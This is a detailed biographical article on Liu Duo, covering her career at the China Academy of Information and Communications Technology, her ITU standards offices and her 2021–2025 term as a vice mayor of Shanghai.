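# Liu Duo: Career at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Later Public Office

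## Education and telecommunications research before 2016

Liu Duo (刘多, born April 1966) is a Chinese telecommunications engineer. In 2016 she became president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute in Beijing, and she was later a vice mayor of Shanghai.

### The institute and its ministry

CAICT is a public institution under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecommunications in China. In Chinese law, public institutions are state bodies that provide services but do not govern. CAICT's service brochure, *产品服务导册* (2021), places it directly under the ministry, and China's government described it in much the same terms in a paper for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2025), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

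Much of the institute's work for the ministry is policy studies and drafting. By its own count in the brochure, CAICT led the drafting support for 17 national-level documents and 112 ministry documents between 2013 and mid-2021. Nine of the national documents came from the State Council and eight from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. "Support" could mean doing background research or writing most of the text.

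The institute also works on technical standards and tests equipment against them, including the tests a device must pass before it may connect to a public network. It did both kinds of work in the trials of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. According to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, MIIT oversaw the trials and CAICT was a key technical certifier in the group that ran 5G development. In its brochure, CAICT describes itself as leading that group. CAICT engineers could therefore help write a policy and the standard, then test an equipment maker's finished product.

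The president of such an institute manages researchers and answers to a ministry. DigiChina observed that senior CAICT leaders often appeared at industry conferences and wrote articles giving MIIT's view of a technology or an industry, while the institute's experts contributed to legislation such as the Cybersecurity Law. The presidency can also lead to a post in the ministry. Sina's *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026) reported that a later president, Yu Xiaohui, had become a vice minister of MIIT.

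For most of the period before 2016, the institute's English name was the China Academy of Telecommunication Research (CATR). Its Chinese name changed along with the ministry above it. According to a membership listing of the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, a blockchain industry group, it began as an academy that the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications founded in 1957. It became the research institute of the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998 and of MIIT in 2008. The English name changed to CAICT in the mid-2010s. ITU still used the old name in 2013. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, used the phrase "previously CATR" in a press release, *Collaboration to Address Areas Including Machine-to-Machine, Mobile Internet and All-IP Communications Services*, while China was still moving its networks to 4G.

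### Two biographical notes

Most of the public record of Liu's early career comes from two short notes on ITU's website. *LIU Duo* dates from 2013, when she was a vice president of CATR, and *Liu Duo* dates from 2017, when she was president of CAICT. The notes differ in several places. Where they agree, they don't independently confirm each other, because notes of this kind usually come from the speaker's own office.

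| | ITU, 2013 | ITU, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Department of Electronic Engineering, 1989 | Department of Radio, bachelor's degree, no year |
| Master's degree | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 1992 | The academy's Institute of Acoustics, no year |
| Main post | Vice president of CATR | President of CAICT from 2016; vice president of CATR, 2011–2015 |
| Offices in ITU's standards arm | Former vice chair of the study group on next-generation networks and of the focus group on internet television | The same two offices, and chair of the Internet of Things initiative |
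| China Communications Standards Association | Deputy secretary general; chair of the committee on ubiquitous networks | Vice chair |
| Other posts | Secretary general of an expert committee and two alliances | Chair of the Alliance of Industrial Internet; vice president of the Internet Society of China |
| Fields of work | Next-generation internet, Internet of Things, cloud computing, software-defined networks, big data | Standards, policy, supervision and strategy for telecommunications, cloud computing, big data, the industrial internet, security and market opening |
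| Prizes and honours | None | Nine ministry prizes, two national titles |

The fields of work changed most, from only technologies in 2013 to a list that by 2017 included telecommunications supervision, market opening and network interconnection, which are a regulator's subjects. The audience may explain some of the difference, since there is little reason to mention market policy in a note for a technical meeting. ITU's *DUO Liu*, a third, undated note for a workshop she moderated, lists the same offices as in 2013, almost word for word.

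### Education

Liu graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1989 and earned a master's degree at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 1992. The years appear only in the 2013 note, and the academy's Institute of Acoustics appears only in the 2017 note, but the two accounts are compatible.

The two notes give different names for her department at Tsinghua, and this difference is harder to resolve. Both notes concern the same degree, so the names could be an older and a newer name for one department, but neither note includes any history of the department.

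The Shanghai Municipal Government's official profile of her, *Vice Mayor*, and an earlier résumé from the same government both list master's degrees in science and in management. The science degree is presumably the one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Neither page gives a school or year for the management degree, and ITU's notes do not mention it. She may have earned it while working at CATR and left it out of notes meant for engineers, or she may have earned it after 2017.

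### From 1992 to the vice presidency of CATR

The official biographies list no employer, job title or project for the years immediately after her master's degree. The 2013 note contains only the remark that she had worked on network technologies "for many years". It is undocumented whether she joined the institute straight from the academy in 1992 or came from elsewhere.

The earliest dated record of Liu's work is Circular 85, from 2006, which founded an ITU group on internet television. In it, the director of ITU's standardization bureau proposed a Ms Liu Duo, of the information ministry's telecommunications research institute, as one of the group's vice chairs. The Chinese version has a different character for her given name (刘铎 instead of 刘多) and marks it as a phonetic rendering, so the translator evidently had only the name in Latin letters. The identification is still safe because both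 of ITU's later notes list this office among hers. Liu was therefore at the institute by mid-2006, at least five years before she joined its leadership.

The next dated record of Liu is from 26 September 2008, when the ITU posted China's candidates for study group chairs and vice chairs. She was one of them, and the posting included her curriculum vitae (ITU, 2008).

She was a vice president of CATR from 2011 to 2015. The notes do not list the departments or projects she was responsible for. The 2017 note gives her professional grade as professor-level senior engineer, which is the top rank for engineers in the state system of professional titles and does not imply a university chair.

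### Standards work at the ITU

All of Liu's international posts were in ITU-T, the ITU's standards arm. Governments and companies send written proposals to its study groups, which turn them into voluntary standards called Recommendations. Network operators and equipment makers rely on these so that systems from different suppliers work together. The chair of a study group runs its meetings and steers the proposals toward a text that members can accept, with help from the vice chairs.

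Liu was a vice chair of Study Group 13, which dealt with next-generation networks. These carry telephone calls, television and data over one shared system, whereas operators had previously run a separate network for each. Between 2009 and 2012, ITU also made the group its lead on cloud computing and on the convergence of fixed and mobile services.

A vice chair could do a good deal of drafting. For example, an engineer at Nortel, a Canadian equipment maker, became a vice chair of Study Group 13 at the 2008 world assembly. According to his ITU biography, he also led the work on requirements for new services and co-chaired one of the group's working parties. For Liu, the notes list only the title, with no Recommendation or working party.

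The sources also don't give the dates of Liu's term as vice chair. Her candidacy in 2008 suggests that it began after that year's assembly, although the list of candidates' papers does not match the names to particular groups. But ITU's list of the group's officers for 2009 to 2012 has twelve vice chairs, and Liu is not one of them. Another CATR engineer, Lintao Jiang, was a vice chair from 2005 to 2008. One guess is that Liu took office after the assembly and left early, and that the list shows only those who served to the end. The only firm point is that her term was over by 2013, when ITU's note described her as a former vice chair.

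Her part in the focus group on internet television (IPTV) is better documented. An ITU-T focus group is a temporary body that is also open to non-members. According to an ITU leaflet, it chooses its own leaders, working methods and goals and finds its own funding. More than 100 experts had met in Geneva in April 2006 and agreed that the new market needed international standards to avoid fragmenting. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, the group's task was to define the requirements and basic architecture of IPTV, coordinate existing standards work elsewhere and find the gaps in it.

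Circular 85 set up a provisional leadership of four. Ghassem Koleyni of Nortel was chair, and the vice chairs were Liu, Simon Jones of the British operator BT, and Chae-Sub Lee of ETRI, a South Korean research institute. Lee later chaired Study Group 13, from 2009. The four had to prepare the first meeting, held in Geneva from 10 to 14 July 2006, which was to confirm them in office and divide the group into working groups. Both of ITU's later notes list Liu simply as vice chair, so the meeting presumably confirmed her. The circular and the notes do not record which sessions she ran or which texts she worked on.

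The focus group produced reports and draft specifications, since a focus group cannot issue standards. ITU's page for the group includes final documents from a meeting in Malta in December 2007. These went through the focus group's parent, Study Group 13, to the study groups responsible for each subject, which were to turn them into draft Recommendations. According to ITU's history, the decision to close the focus group came in April 2007, eight months before the Malta meeting, so either Study Group 13 decided well in advance or the date is wrong.

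Liu's third ITU-T office, chair of the Global Standards Initiative on the Internet of Things (the connection of everyday objects and machines to data networks), appears only in the 2017 note. Its absence from the 2013 note may mean that she took it up later or that the earlier list was incomplete. In an ITU-T global standards initiative, several study groups meet on a subject at the same place and time, under one work plan, so that their specialists can deal with related questions together. The initiative has no standing as a body, and the Recommendations still come from the study groups. Its chair would therefore have had more to do with coordinating other groups' work than with approving texts.

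### Offices in Chinese standards bodies

In 2013 Liu was also deputy secretary general of the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), which drafts Chinese telecommunications standards, and chair of its tenth technical committee, on ubiquitous networks. "Ubiquitous network" is an older term for much of what engineers now call the Internet of Things, networks that connect objects and sensors as well as people. The committee's subject overlapped with her later initiative at ITU-T. An engineer active in both organizations could take a proposal from one to the other, but ITU's notes do not list a standard for which she did this.

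At the time, she was also secretary general of the China Next Generation Internet Expert Committee, the Interactive Media Alliance of China and the Broadband Development Alliance. The notes list these posts without dates.

### Prizes and honours

According to the 2017 note, Liu won nine ministry prizes for progress in science and technology: three first prizes, two second prizes and four third prizes. She also held two national titles, translated in the note as "National Woman Pace-Setter" and "National Outstanding Technology Worker". The note does not include the years of the prizes or titles, the projects behind the prizes, or the names of any colleagues who shared them.

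The nine prizes came from the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications and its successor, the Ministry of Information Industry, which MIIT replaced in 2008. If the note names the right ministries, all nine date from 2008 or earlier, before she joined CATR's leadership, and some were probably for work from the years after 1992 for which her biographies list no employer.

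## President of CAICT from 2016

### Dates of the presidency

Liu became president of CAICT in 2016. ITU's 2017 note gives only the year, but her predecessor's career helps narrow the date. Cao Shumin (曹淑敏), an engineer who had led the institute since 2011, was still president in March 2016, according to Boao Forum for Asia's *CAO Shumin* (2016), a conference speaker profile. In August, Cao became acting mayor of Yingtan, in Jiangxi province. Liu therefore took over between mid-March and the end of December, most likely in August or soon after.

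ITU's note lists Liu as a vice president of CATR from 2011 to 2015 and as president of CAICT from 2016, but Cao was still president for at least the first ten weeks of 2016. Liu probably remained a vice president until she took over. The note may give 2015 as the end of her vice presidency only because the institute was changing its English name at about that time and the name CATR was going out of use.

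The Shanghai Municipal Government describes Liu as a Communist Party member, but neither its résumé nor ITU's note lists a Party post at CAICT. She may still have held one, since Chinese public institutions usually have a Party committee alongside the management, and the same person can sit in both. A later president, Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖), was also deputy Party secretary, according to Sina.

The end of her presidency is harder to date than the beginning, and the Shanghai résumé does not give the date because it omits her earlier employers. She was still president on 25 May 2020, when the state broadcaster CGTN published an interview with her, *NPC deputy highlights importance of telecom advancements* (Zheng, 2020). The website of China's State Council, the country's cabinet, carried nearly the same text two days later. She therefore led CAICT for at least three years and four months, and probably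 longer, before she moved to Shanghai.

Yu, Liu's successor, also came from inside the institute. The exact date Yu took over is not established. ITU's 2014 speaker's note, *YU Xiaohui*, lists Yu as chief engineer of CATR, with more than 23 years of research on industry strategy, policy and networks. Yu also led the Chinese technical experts in a project with the European Union on green smart cities. In September 2026 the State Council appointed Yu a vice minister of MIIT. Cao, Liu and Yu all went on from the institute to government office, Cao and Liu in cities and Yu in the ministry.

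### Offices held alongside the presidency

In 2017 Liu was chair of the Alliance of Industrial Internet, vice chair of the standards association CCSA and vice president of the Internet Society of China. ITU's note lists all three posts as current but does not give their start dates.

The alliance promotes the industrial internet, which connects factory equipment, products and business systems through data networks. Its members are companies and research institutes. Cao chaired it in March 2016 while also president of CAICT, so the chair seems to have passed to Liu with the presidency. The Boao Forum for Asia profile also lists Cao as chair of the IMT-2020 (5G) Promotion Group, which ran China's 5G development. That post apparently did not pass to Liu, since ITU's list of Liu's posts a year later does not include it.

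By June 2023, after Liu's term, the alliance had more than 2,500 Chinese and foreign members from over 80 industries, according to ministry figures in China Daily's *China to draft new policies promoting industrial internet*. It is unknown how much of its growth came while she was chair.

Her office at CCSA was more senior than the post of deputy secretary general she had held there in 2013. The Internet Society of China is an industry association of internet companies, network operators and research bodies. With these two posts and the alliance, Liu led a ministry's research institute and also had a leading position in the bodies through which companies agreed on standards and took part in policy. That was useful to MIIT, which needed industry to adopt its programmes, and to companies that wanted to reach the ministry's advisers. ITU's note contains nothing on what Liu did in any of these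 offices.

### Deputy to the National People's Congress

In May 2020 Liu was a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, according to both versions of the CGTN interview. Deputies serve five-year terms, so she belonged to the congress that first met in March 2018, though she could have joined later to fill a vacancy.

The NPC is easy to confuse with the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body whose national committee meets at the same time each year. The two meetings are known in China as the "Two Sessions". People do not normally sit in both bodies at once, so Liu was probably not a member of the CPPCC's national committee in 2020. Yu did sit on that committee, in the term that began in 2023.

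NPC deputies can submit proposals at the annual session. Zheng reported that deputies had submitted more proposals on AI that year because of new investment in the field, but did not attribute any of them to Liu. Liu said she aimed, as a deputy, to promote the healthy development of the sector and apply new technology in more fields.

### The industrial internet

In September 2016, at about the time Liu took over, CAICT published *电信业转型发展白皮书* (2016), a white paper on the transformation of the telecommunications industry. The paper is in the institute's name, so its analysis cannot be credited to Liu personally. It explains well why the institute focused on factories in the following years.

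The white paper examined traditional network operators, which had once grown by signing up subscribers and selling telephone calls. Internet services that run over the operators' networks, such as messaging apps, had replaced many of those calls. The operators now depended on selling data, but free Wi-Fi was pushing the price down. Consumers wanted ever more data but had reached the limit of what they would pay, so traffic rose much faster than revenue. CAICT called this a "scissors gap" and recommended that operators find new services, business models and groups of customers.

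Factories were among the possible customers. MIIT began drafting national guidelines on the industrial internet that same month, September 2016. According to the briefing transcript published by China's State Council (2017), the work took a year and involved other members of the government's leading group on manufacturing. The State Council approved the guidelines on 30 October 2017. Four days later, Chen Zhaoxiong, a vice minister of MIIT, presented them to the press with two of the ministry's department heads. Chen described the industrial internet as infrastructure for an industrial economy and as the way the internet would spread from consumption to production.

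By May 2018 the government had approved a three-year development plan for the industrial internet and a work plan for the group in charge of the programme, according to China Daily's *Official: More efforts to develop China's industrial internet*. The long-term goal was for China to lead the world in key parts of the field by 2035. In March 2020 MIIT issued a further notice with 20 measures in six areas, including new infrastructure, pilot projects and policy support. The trade paper China Electronics News (2020) invited experts from research institutes to explain the notice. One commentator argued that the pandemic had weakened demand at home and abroad, and that the industrial internet could attract private investment and help steady growth.

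CAICT's role in this is clearest in its research and in the alliance. In May 2019 it released a report on the industrial internet. China Services Info's *Industrial internet efforts gaining traction in China* cited the report along with an example from Haier, the country's largest maker of home appliances. Haier's platform, COSMOPlat, collects data from consumers, suppliers and factories so that companies can mass-produce customized products. Haier had used it to open 11 connected factories around the world.

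The institute may also have helped write the 2017 guidelines, since it supported the drafting of several State Council documents in those years and the subject was close to its specialty. Chen, however, credited the ministry and the leading group.

Most figures on the programme's results come from the ministry that ran it. In September 2020 an MIIT official told a conference in Qingdao that China had more than 70 industrial internet platforms with regional influence, and that over 350,000 industrial enterprises had connected to cloud platforms (China Services Info, *China's industrial internet enters fast lane, official says*, 2020). By June 2023 the ministry counted 240 influential platforms. These figures show that many companies signed up, but not whether they became more productive, which was the purpose of the policy.

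Liu's role was to chair the alliance and head the institute. In the 2020 interview, her closest recorded statement on the subject, she described the task as "how to use new information technology to enable other industries". She referred to manufacturing only indirectly, as part of the "real economy", together with public health and other areas that affect people's livelihoods.

### 5G, data centres and economic forecasts

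China began commercial 5G service in 2019, during Liu's presidency. CAICT had already helped run the technical trials, and its work now included making the economic case for the networks and looking for industries that would use them. GSMA's *5G Use Cases for Verticals China 2020* (2020), a report on 5G use in Chinese industries, includes profiles of both GSMA and CAICT, so the two organizations probably produced it together.

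When Liu spoke to CGTN in May 2020, operators had built almost 200,000 5G base stations and expected to add another 500,000 by the end of the year. Most of the new stations were for standalone networks, which have their own 5G core and do not rely on 4G. The expectation was about right. According to a later report on the State Council's website, China had over 718,000 stations by February 2021, roughly 70% of the world's total, and more than 200 million 5G subscribers.

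In its best-known 5G forecast, CAICT expected China to spend 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) on building 5G networks, and this to lead to more than 3.5 trillion yuan of investment by suppliers and related industries by 2025. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2023) reported these figures without dating the original forecast, so it is unclear whether CAICT made it during Liu's term. Nearly three-quarters of the forecast investment is indirect, so the forecast depends heavily on how much of that indirect investment would have happened anyway.

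Liu reasoned similarly about data centres, telling Zheng that building them would "directly boost investment" because the industry needs so much capital, and that this would be a trend in the digital economy. This is an argument for construction as economic stimulus, a pressing concern in the first months of the pandemic. The argument does not cover whether there would be enough demand for the centres or what they would cost to run.

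Running costs have since become a large part of the debate. In China Securities Journal's *筑牢人工智能发展核心底座* (2026), NPC deputy Yang Jianyu, who heads China Mobile's Zhejiang company, called the poor match between computing and electricity a key constraint on the industry. Yang said a medium-sized data centre with 5,000 racks uses about as much power as 100,000 households, and wanted energy-intensive AI training to move to western China.

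The institute is also a standard source for the size of China's digital economy. In *Understanding and Seizing New Opportunities in the Smart Economy* (Huang 2026), a Peking University economist cited CAICT statistics that put industries "highly correlated with the digital economy" at over 40% of the national economy. A share that large must include much ordinary business that uses digital technology, as well as telecommunications and software. The figure dates from after Liu's presidency.

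### Artificial intelligence

Liu also briefly discussed AI in the 2020 interview, as one of several technologies. She said it had wide uses in security, finance and the response to the epidemic. In CGTN's translation, she said that "our AI Development Union" had collected some 500 examples of its use in the epidemic, including thermal imaging to detect people with a fever. The union was probably the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose Chinese name includes the word for "development". Her use of "our" suggests that CAICT was closely connected with it.

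The exercise collected cases, which show where people tried a technology but not how well it worked. A thermal camera, for instance, measures skin temperature and misses infected people who have no fever. CGTN's report gives no results for any of the 500 cases.

Liu also expected China's AI industry to reach 90 billion yuan in 2020 and thought it could grow by 30%. In China Securities Journal, Yang put the core AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. At 30% a year, 90 billion yuan would have grown to only about 330 billion by then. Reaching 1.2 trillion would have required growth of nearly 70% every year, but Yang put growth in 2025 at 33%. The two figures therefore probably cover different sets of companies, so the later one is a poor test of Liu's forecast.

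In the interview, she discussed applications and growth and did not mention the risks of AI. Because this was a short television report on the economy, the omission is weak evidence of what she thought about safety.

In 2021, after the May 2020 interview, CAICT published a white paper on trustworthy AI, meaning AI that meets requirements such as reliability, explainability, data protection and clear responsibility. It is unclear whether Liu was still president at the time, because there is no firm date for the end of her term.

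At a forum in April 2026, a CAICT representative named Yu, presumably Yu Xiaohui, warned that users tended to underestimate AI's safety risks, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). CAICT estimated that 15 to 30 percent of the safety-related issues in mainstream large language models, the systems behind chatbots, still needed fixing.

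## Vice mayor of Shanghai and afterwards

### From the institute to the city

Liu became a vice mayor of Shanghai at the end of 2021. Lists of the city's leaders date her appointment to 29 December, the day another vice mayor, Tang Zhiping, left office. She may have stayed at CAICT for all of the nineteen months between May 2020 and her appointment, or spent part of that time in another post.

The city's profiles of the vice mayor do not mention CAICT, but several matching details together leave little doubt that she and the CAICT president are the same person. Both are women named 刘多, and the given name is unusual. The vice mayor was born in April 1966, so she was 23 in the summer of 1989, when the future CAICT president graduated from Tsinghua. That was a normal age to graduate, since Tsinghua degrees then took five years. The vice mayor's science degree also fits ITU's note on the president.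 Their terms of office do not overlap, and the vice mayor's duties included science and, later, data.

The standing committee of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress, the city's legislature, must have appointed Liu, since the congress was not in session in late December. The congress elects the mayor and vice mayors at the start of each five-year term, and its standing committee can appoint and remove them between sessions. The committee follows the congress's *Regulations on the Appointment and Removal of the Personnel of State Organs* (2022), which date from 1990.

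Liu remained vice mayor when the term ended a year later. On 15 January 2023, a new congress closed its first session after electing the city's leaders, including Gong Zheng as mayor and Liu as one of eight vice mayors. An official quoted in China Daily's *Shanghai's new leadership elected* (2023) referred to a municipal government leadership of nine, which matches the mayor and eight vice mayors.

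### What a vice mayor does

Shanghai is a province-level city directly under the central government, so its vice mayors have the same rank as provincial vice governors. Chinese law makes the head of a local government responsible for all of its work, and the deputies assist. Huangpu District, in central Shanghai, cited this rule in 2025 when it divided work among its leaders. The district head led the government as a whole, and most of the deputies were each assigned subjects to handle, departments to supervise and outside bodies to keep in touch with. One deputy's only task was aid to the western province of Qinghai.

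The city government works in the same way. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Vice-Mayor and Acting Mayor of Shanghai* (2026), the acting mayor oversees the government's "comprehensive operations", while each vice mayor has set fields. A vice mayor's control also varies by field. Wu Qing, the executive vice mayor until July 2023, was in charge of economic development and emergency management but only assisted with public finance and auditing, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Executive Vice Mayor*.

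Each department also has a director who runs it day to day. On science policy, for example, Liu ranked between the mayor and the director of the Science and Technology Commission. She could coordinate the commission's work with that of other departments and take problems to the mayor, but this does not necessarily mean that she devised the commission's policies.

### Her duties

The city published at least two descriptions of Liu's duties.

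| | Undated page | Page dated 30 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects in both | Science and technology; ecology and environment; the innovation centre | The same three |
| Further subjects | None | Culture and tourism; data development and management; urban digital transformation; the committee for Sun Yat-sen and Soong Ching-ling relics |
| Departments supervised | Science and Technology Commission; Bureau of Ecology and Environment; innovation centre office | Science and Technology Commission; Bureau of Ecology and Environment; Administration of Culture and Tourism; Data Bureau |
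| Other posts | Director of the innovation centre office and of the Zhangjiang high-tech park administration | None |

The undated page is probably the older of the two, from the first half of 2022. On 5 July 2022, the city government made Liu head of its tourism development leading group, which coordinates departments, and director of the committee that manages the Sheshan National Tourist Resort in the city's western suburbs. She took over both posts from Chen Tong, a vice mayor who left office later that month. The undated page does not mention tourism, which suggests that the city wrote it before the handover, although the city may have been slow to update its website.

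The longer list must reflect a division of work from the second half of 2023. Wu Qing, who left in July, had been responsible for urban digital transformation, the use of digital technology in a city's economy, services and administration. The city's pages for Liu and for Chen Jie, who became a vice mayor that same month, are both dated 30 November 2023, so they probably went online together, some time after the leaders had divided up the work. By then Liu also had a more ceremonial duty, responsibility for the committee for relics of Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Chinese republic, and his wife Soong Ching-ling, both of whom had lived in Shanghai.

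Liu was again working on data and digital transformation, which she had dealt with at CAICT. But Chen oversaw the Commission of Economy and Informatization, the city's nearest counterpart to MIIT, and the city's Radio Management Bureau. The industrial internet, the main industrial programme of Liu's years at CAICT, would therefore have fallen mostly to Chen. The two vice mayors probably shared responsibility for AI, with Liu covering research and Chen covering industry.

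### The innovation centre and Zhangjiang

The term "innovation centre" in Liu's list of duties refers to a long-running policy of making Shanghai itself a centre of science and technology with worldwide influence. Liu directed the office that coordinates this work across the city government. She also directed the administration of Zhangjiang, the city's best-known high-tech area, which is in Pudong in eastern Shanghai.

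The two posts are related because the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality describes Zhangjiang Science City as the core area of the innovation centre. The city's July 2021 development plan for the science city, which came about five months before Liu's appointment, lists eight major national research facilities, finished or under construction. Several produce intense light for experiments, including a synchrotron, which researchers use to study the structure of materials and proteins, and a laser that had set a world record for peak pulse power. The plan also lists research centres for brain science, drugs, and autonomous and unmanned systems.

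The high-tech zone that the administration covers is larger than the science city. Chongming, an island district at the mouth of the Yangtze, has a park in the zone with its own management committee. In March 2022 the Chongming district government put its district head in charge of that committee, whose members included the heads of local bureaus and managers from the island's shipyards. The committee's office was in the district's science and technology commission. If the other parks had similar arrangements, the districts held much of the practical control, and the central administration's task was largely to coordinate them.

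Zhangjiang continued to grow. In an undated progress report, the Science and Technology Commission counted 82 major projects in a fourth round of construction, all of which had started, with a total investment of about 120 billion yuan. More than 30 companies that build specialized applications on large AI models had moved into a new cluster for such firms, and a national centre for humanoid robots had opened. Some of this probably happened while Liu was in office. Her contribution is unknown, and many others were involved, including universities, companies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

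It is also unclear how long she kept the two directorships. The 2023 page still lists the innovation centre among her subjects but does not mention either post.

### A speech on science communication

On 20 August 2022 Liu spoke at the first Shanghai Science Communication Conference about how the city should explain science to the public. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality published an account two days later, *Make Shanghai Shine as an S&T Center* (2022). Liu argued that residents' scientific literacy increasingly affects how well a city can compete. She began with the city's history, from Xu Guangqi's translation of Euclid's *Elements* to the mass production of penicillin and the synthesis of bovine insulin.

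Liu said that Shanghai had 285 municipal sites for popular science, such as the Shanghai Science and Technology Museum, and 29 innovation workstations for young people, or about one facility for every 80,000 people. She also said that 24.3% of residents were scientifically literate, the highest share in China. The literacy rate is a better measure of results than the number of facilities, but it could also reflect the many graduates who live in Shanghai, so it does not show that the facilities were effective.

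New media had changed how people get information, and Liu proposed three responses. The first was to create more places where the public could learn about science. She wanted high-quality venues with features based on AI and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). Libraries and cultural centres would also take on popular science, and companies and public institutions would open sites suited to their industry or field.

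Her second proposal was to make science communication a profession. Universities with suitable staff would develop it as an academic subject, and the city would include science communicators in its training programmes and awards for skilled workers. Research institutes, schools and companies would take part too. Liu also wanted specialist agencies that could tailor services to people's interests.

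The third proposal was international exchange. Shanghai would bring in foreign scientists and agencies, hold regular events and produce material that met international standards. Liu presented the conference as a way to carry out President Xi Jinping's instruction to treat popular science and innovation as "two wings" of equal importance.

AI was only a small part of the speech, as a way to improve exhibits. The proposals were broad, and the published account gives no budget, deadline or responsible department, so it is hard to tell which ones the city adopted.

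Neither list of her duties includes the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, the city's large annual AI event. Her responsibility for science and data would have given her a reason to attend, but it is not evidence that she organized the conference or set its programme.

### Removal in September 2025

The standing committee of the municipal people's congress removed Liu as vice mayor at its 24th meeting, in late September 2025. A translated news brief, *The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress Standing Committee voted* (2025), is dated 26 September and places the meeting on that day. However, a copy of the brief dates from the 25th, so the vote may have taken place a day earlier. Liu had been a vice mayor for almost three years and nine months, if the lists of city leaders have the right date for her appointment.

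At the same meeting, the committee removed the heads of three departments: Zhang Ying of the Economic and Information Commission, Jiang Rui of the Civil Affairs Bureau and Yan Bo of the Ecological Environment Bureau. Of the three, only the Ecological Environment Bureau appears in Liu's list of duties. Standing committees usually deal with many personnel changes in one sitting, so the timing is not evidence that these changes had the same cause.

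The brief gives no reason for any of the removals. In English, "removed" suggests a punishment, but the usual Chinese term, 免去, means only that someone no longer holds the post. Officials use it for promotions, transfers, retirements and unwelcome departures. The city used the same word in July 2022 when Liu replaced Chen Tong in the tourism posts. Chinese law has a separate term, 撤职, for dismissal as a penalty.

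A year later, on 4 September 2026, the standing committee removed another vice mayor, Xie Dong, and appointed Wang Huajie, again with no reason stated in the city government's notice. At the same meeting, by contrast, the committee accepted Mayor Gong Zheng's request to resign, and Zhu Zhongming became acting mayor. The wording of Liu's removal was therefore ordinary for a vice mayor and does not indicate why she left.

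### Since September 2025

Liu has not returned to the city's leadership. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Municipal Government Leaders*, a list from 2026, shows Wu Wei as executive vice mayor and seven others as vice mayors, but does not include Liu. The list still includes Xie Dong, so it must date from before the September meeting. Some unofficial online lists still showed Liu as a vice mayor after that meeting, evidently because nobody had updated them.

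She has no documented later post, whether in government, a company, a university or an advisory body such as the CPPCC. No announcement of her retirement is documented either.
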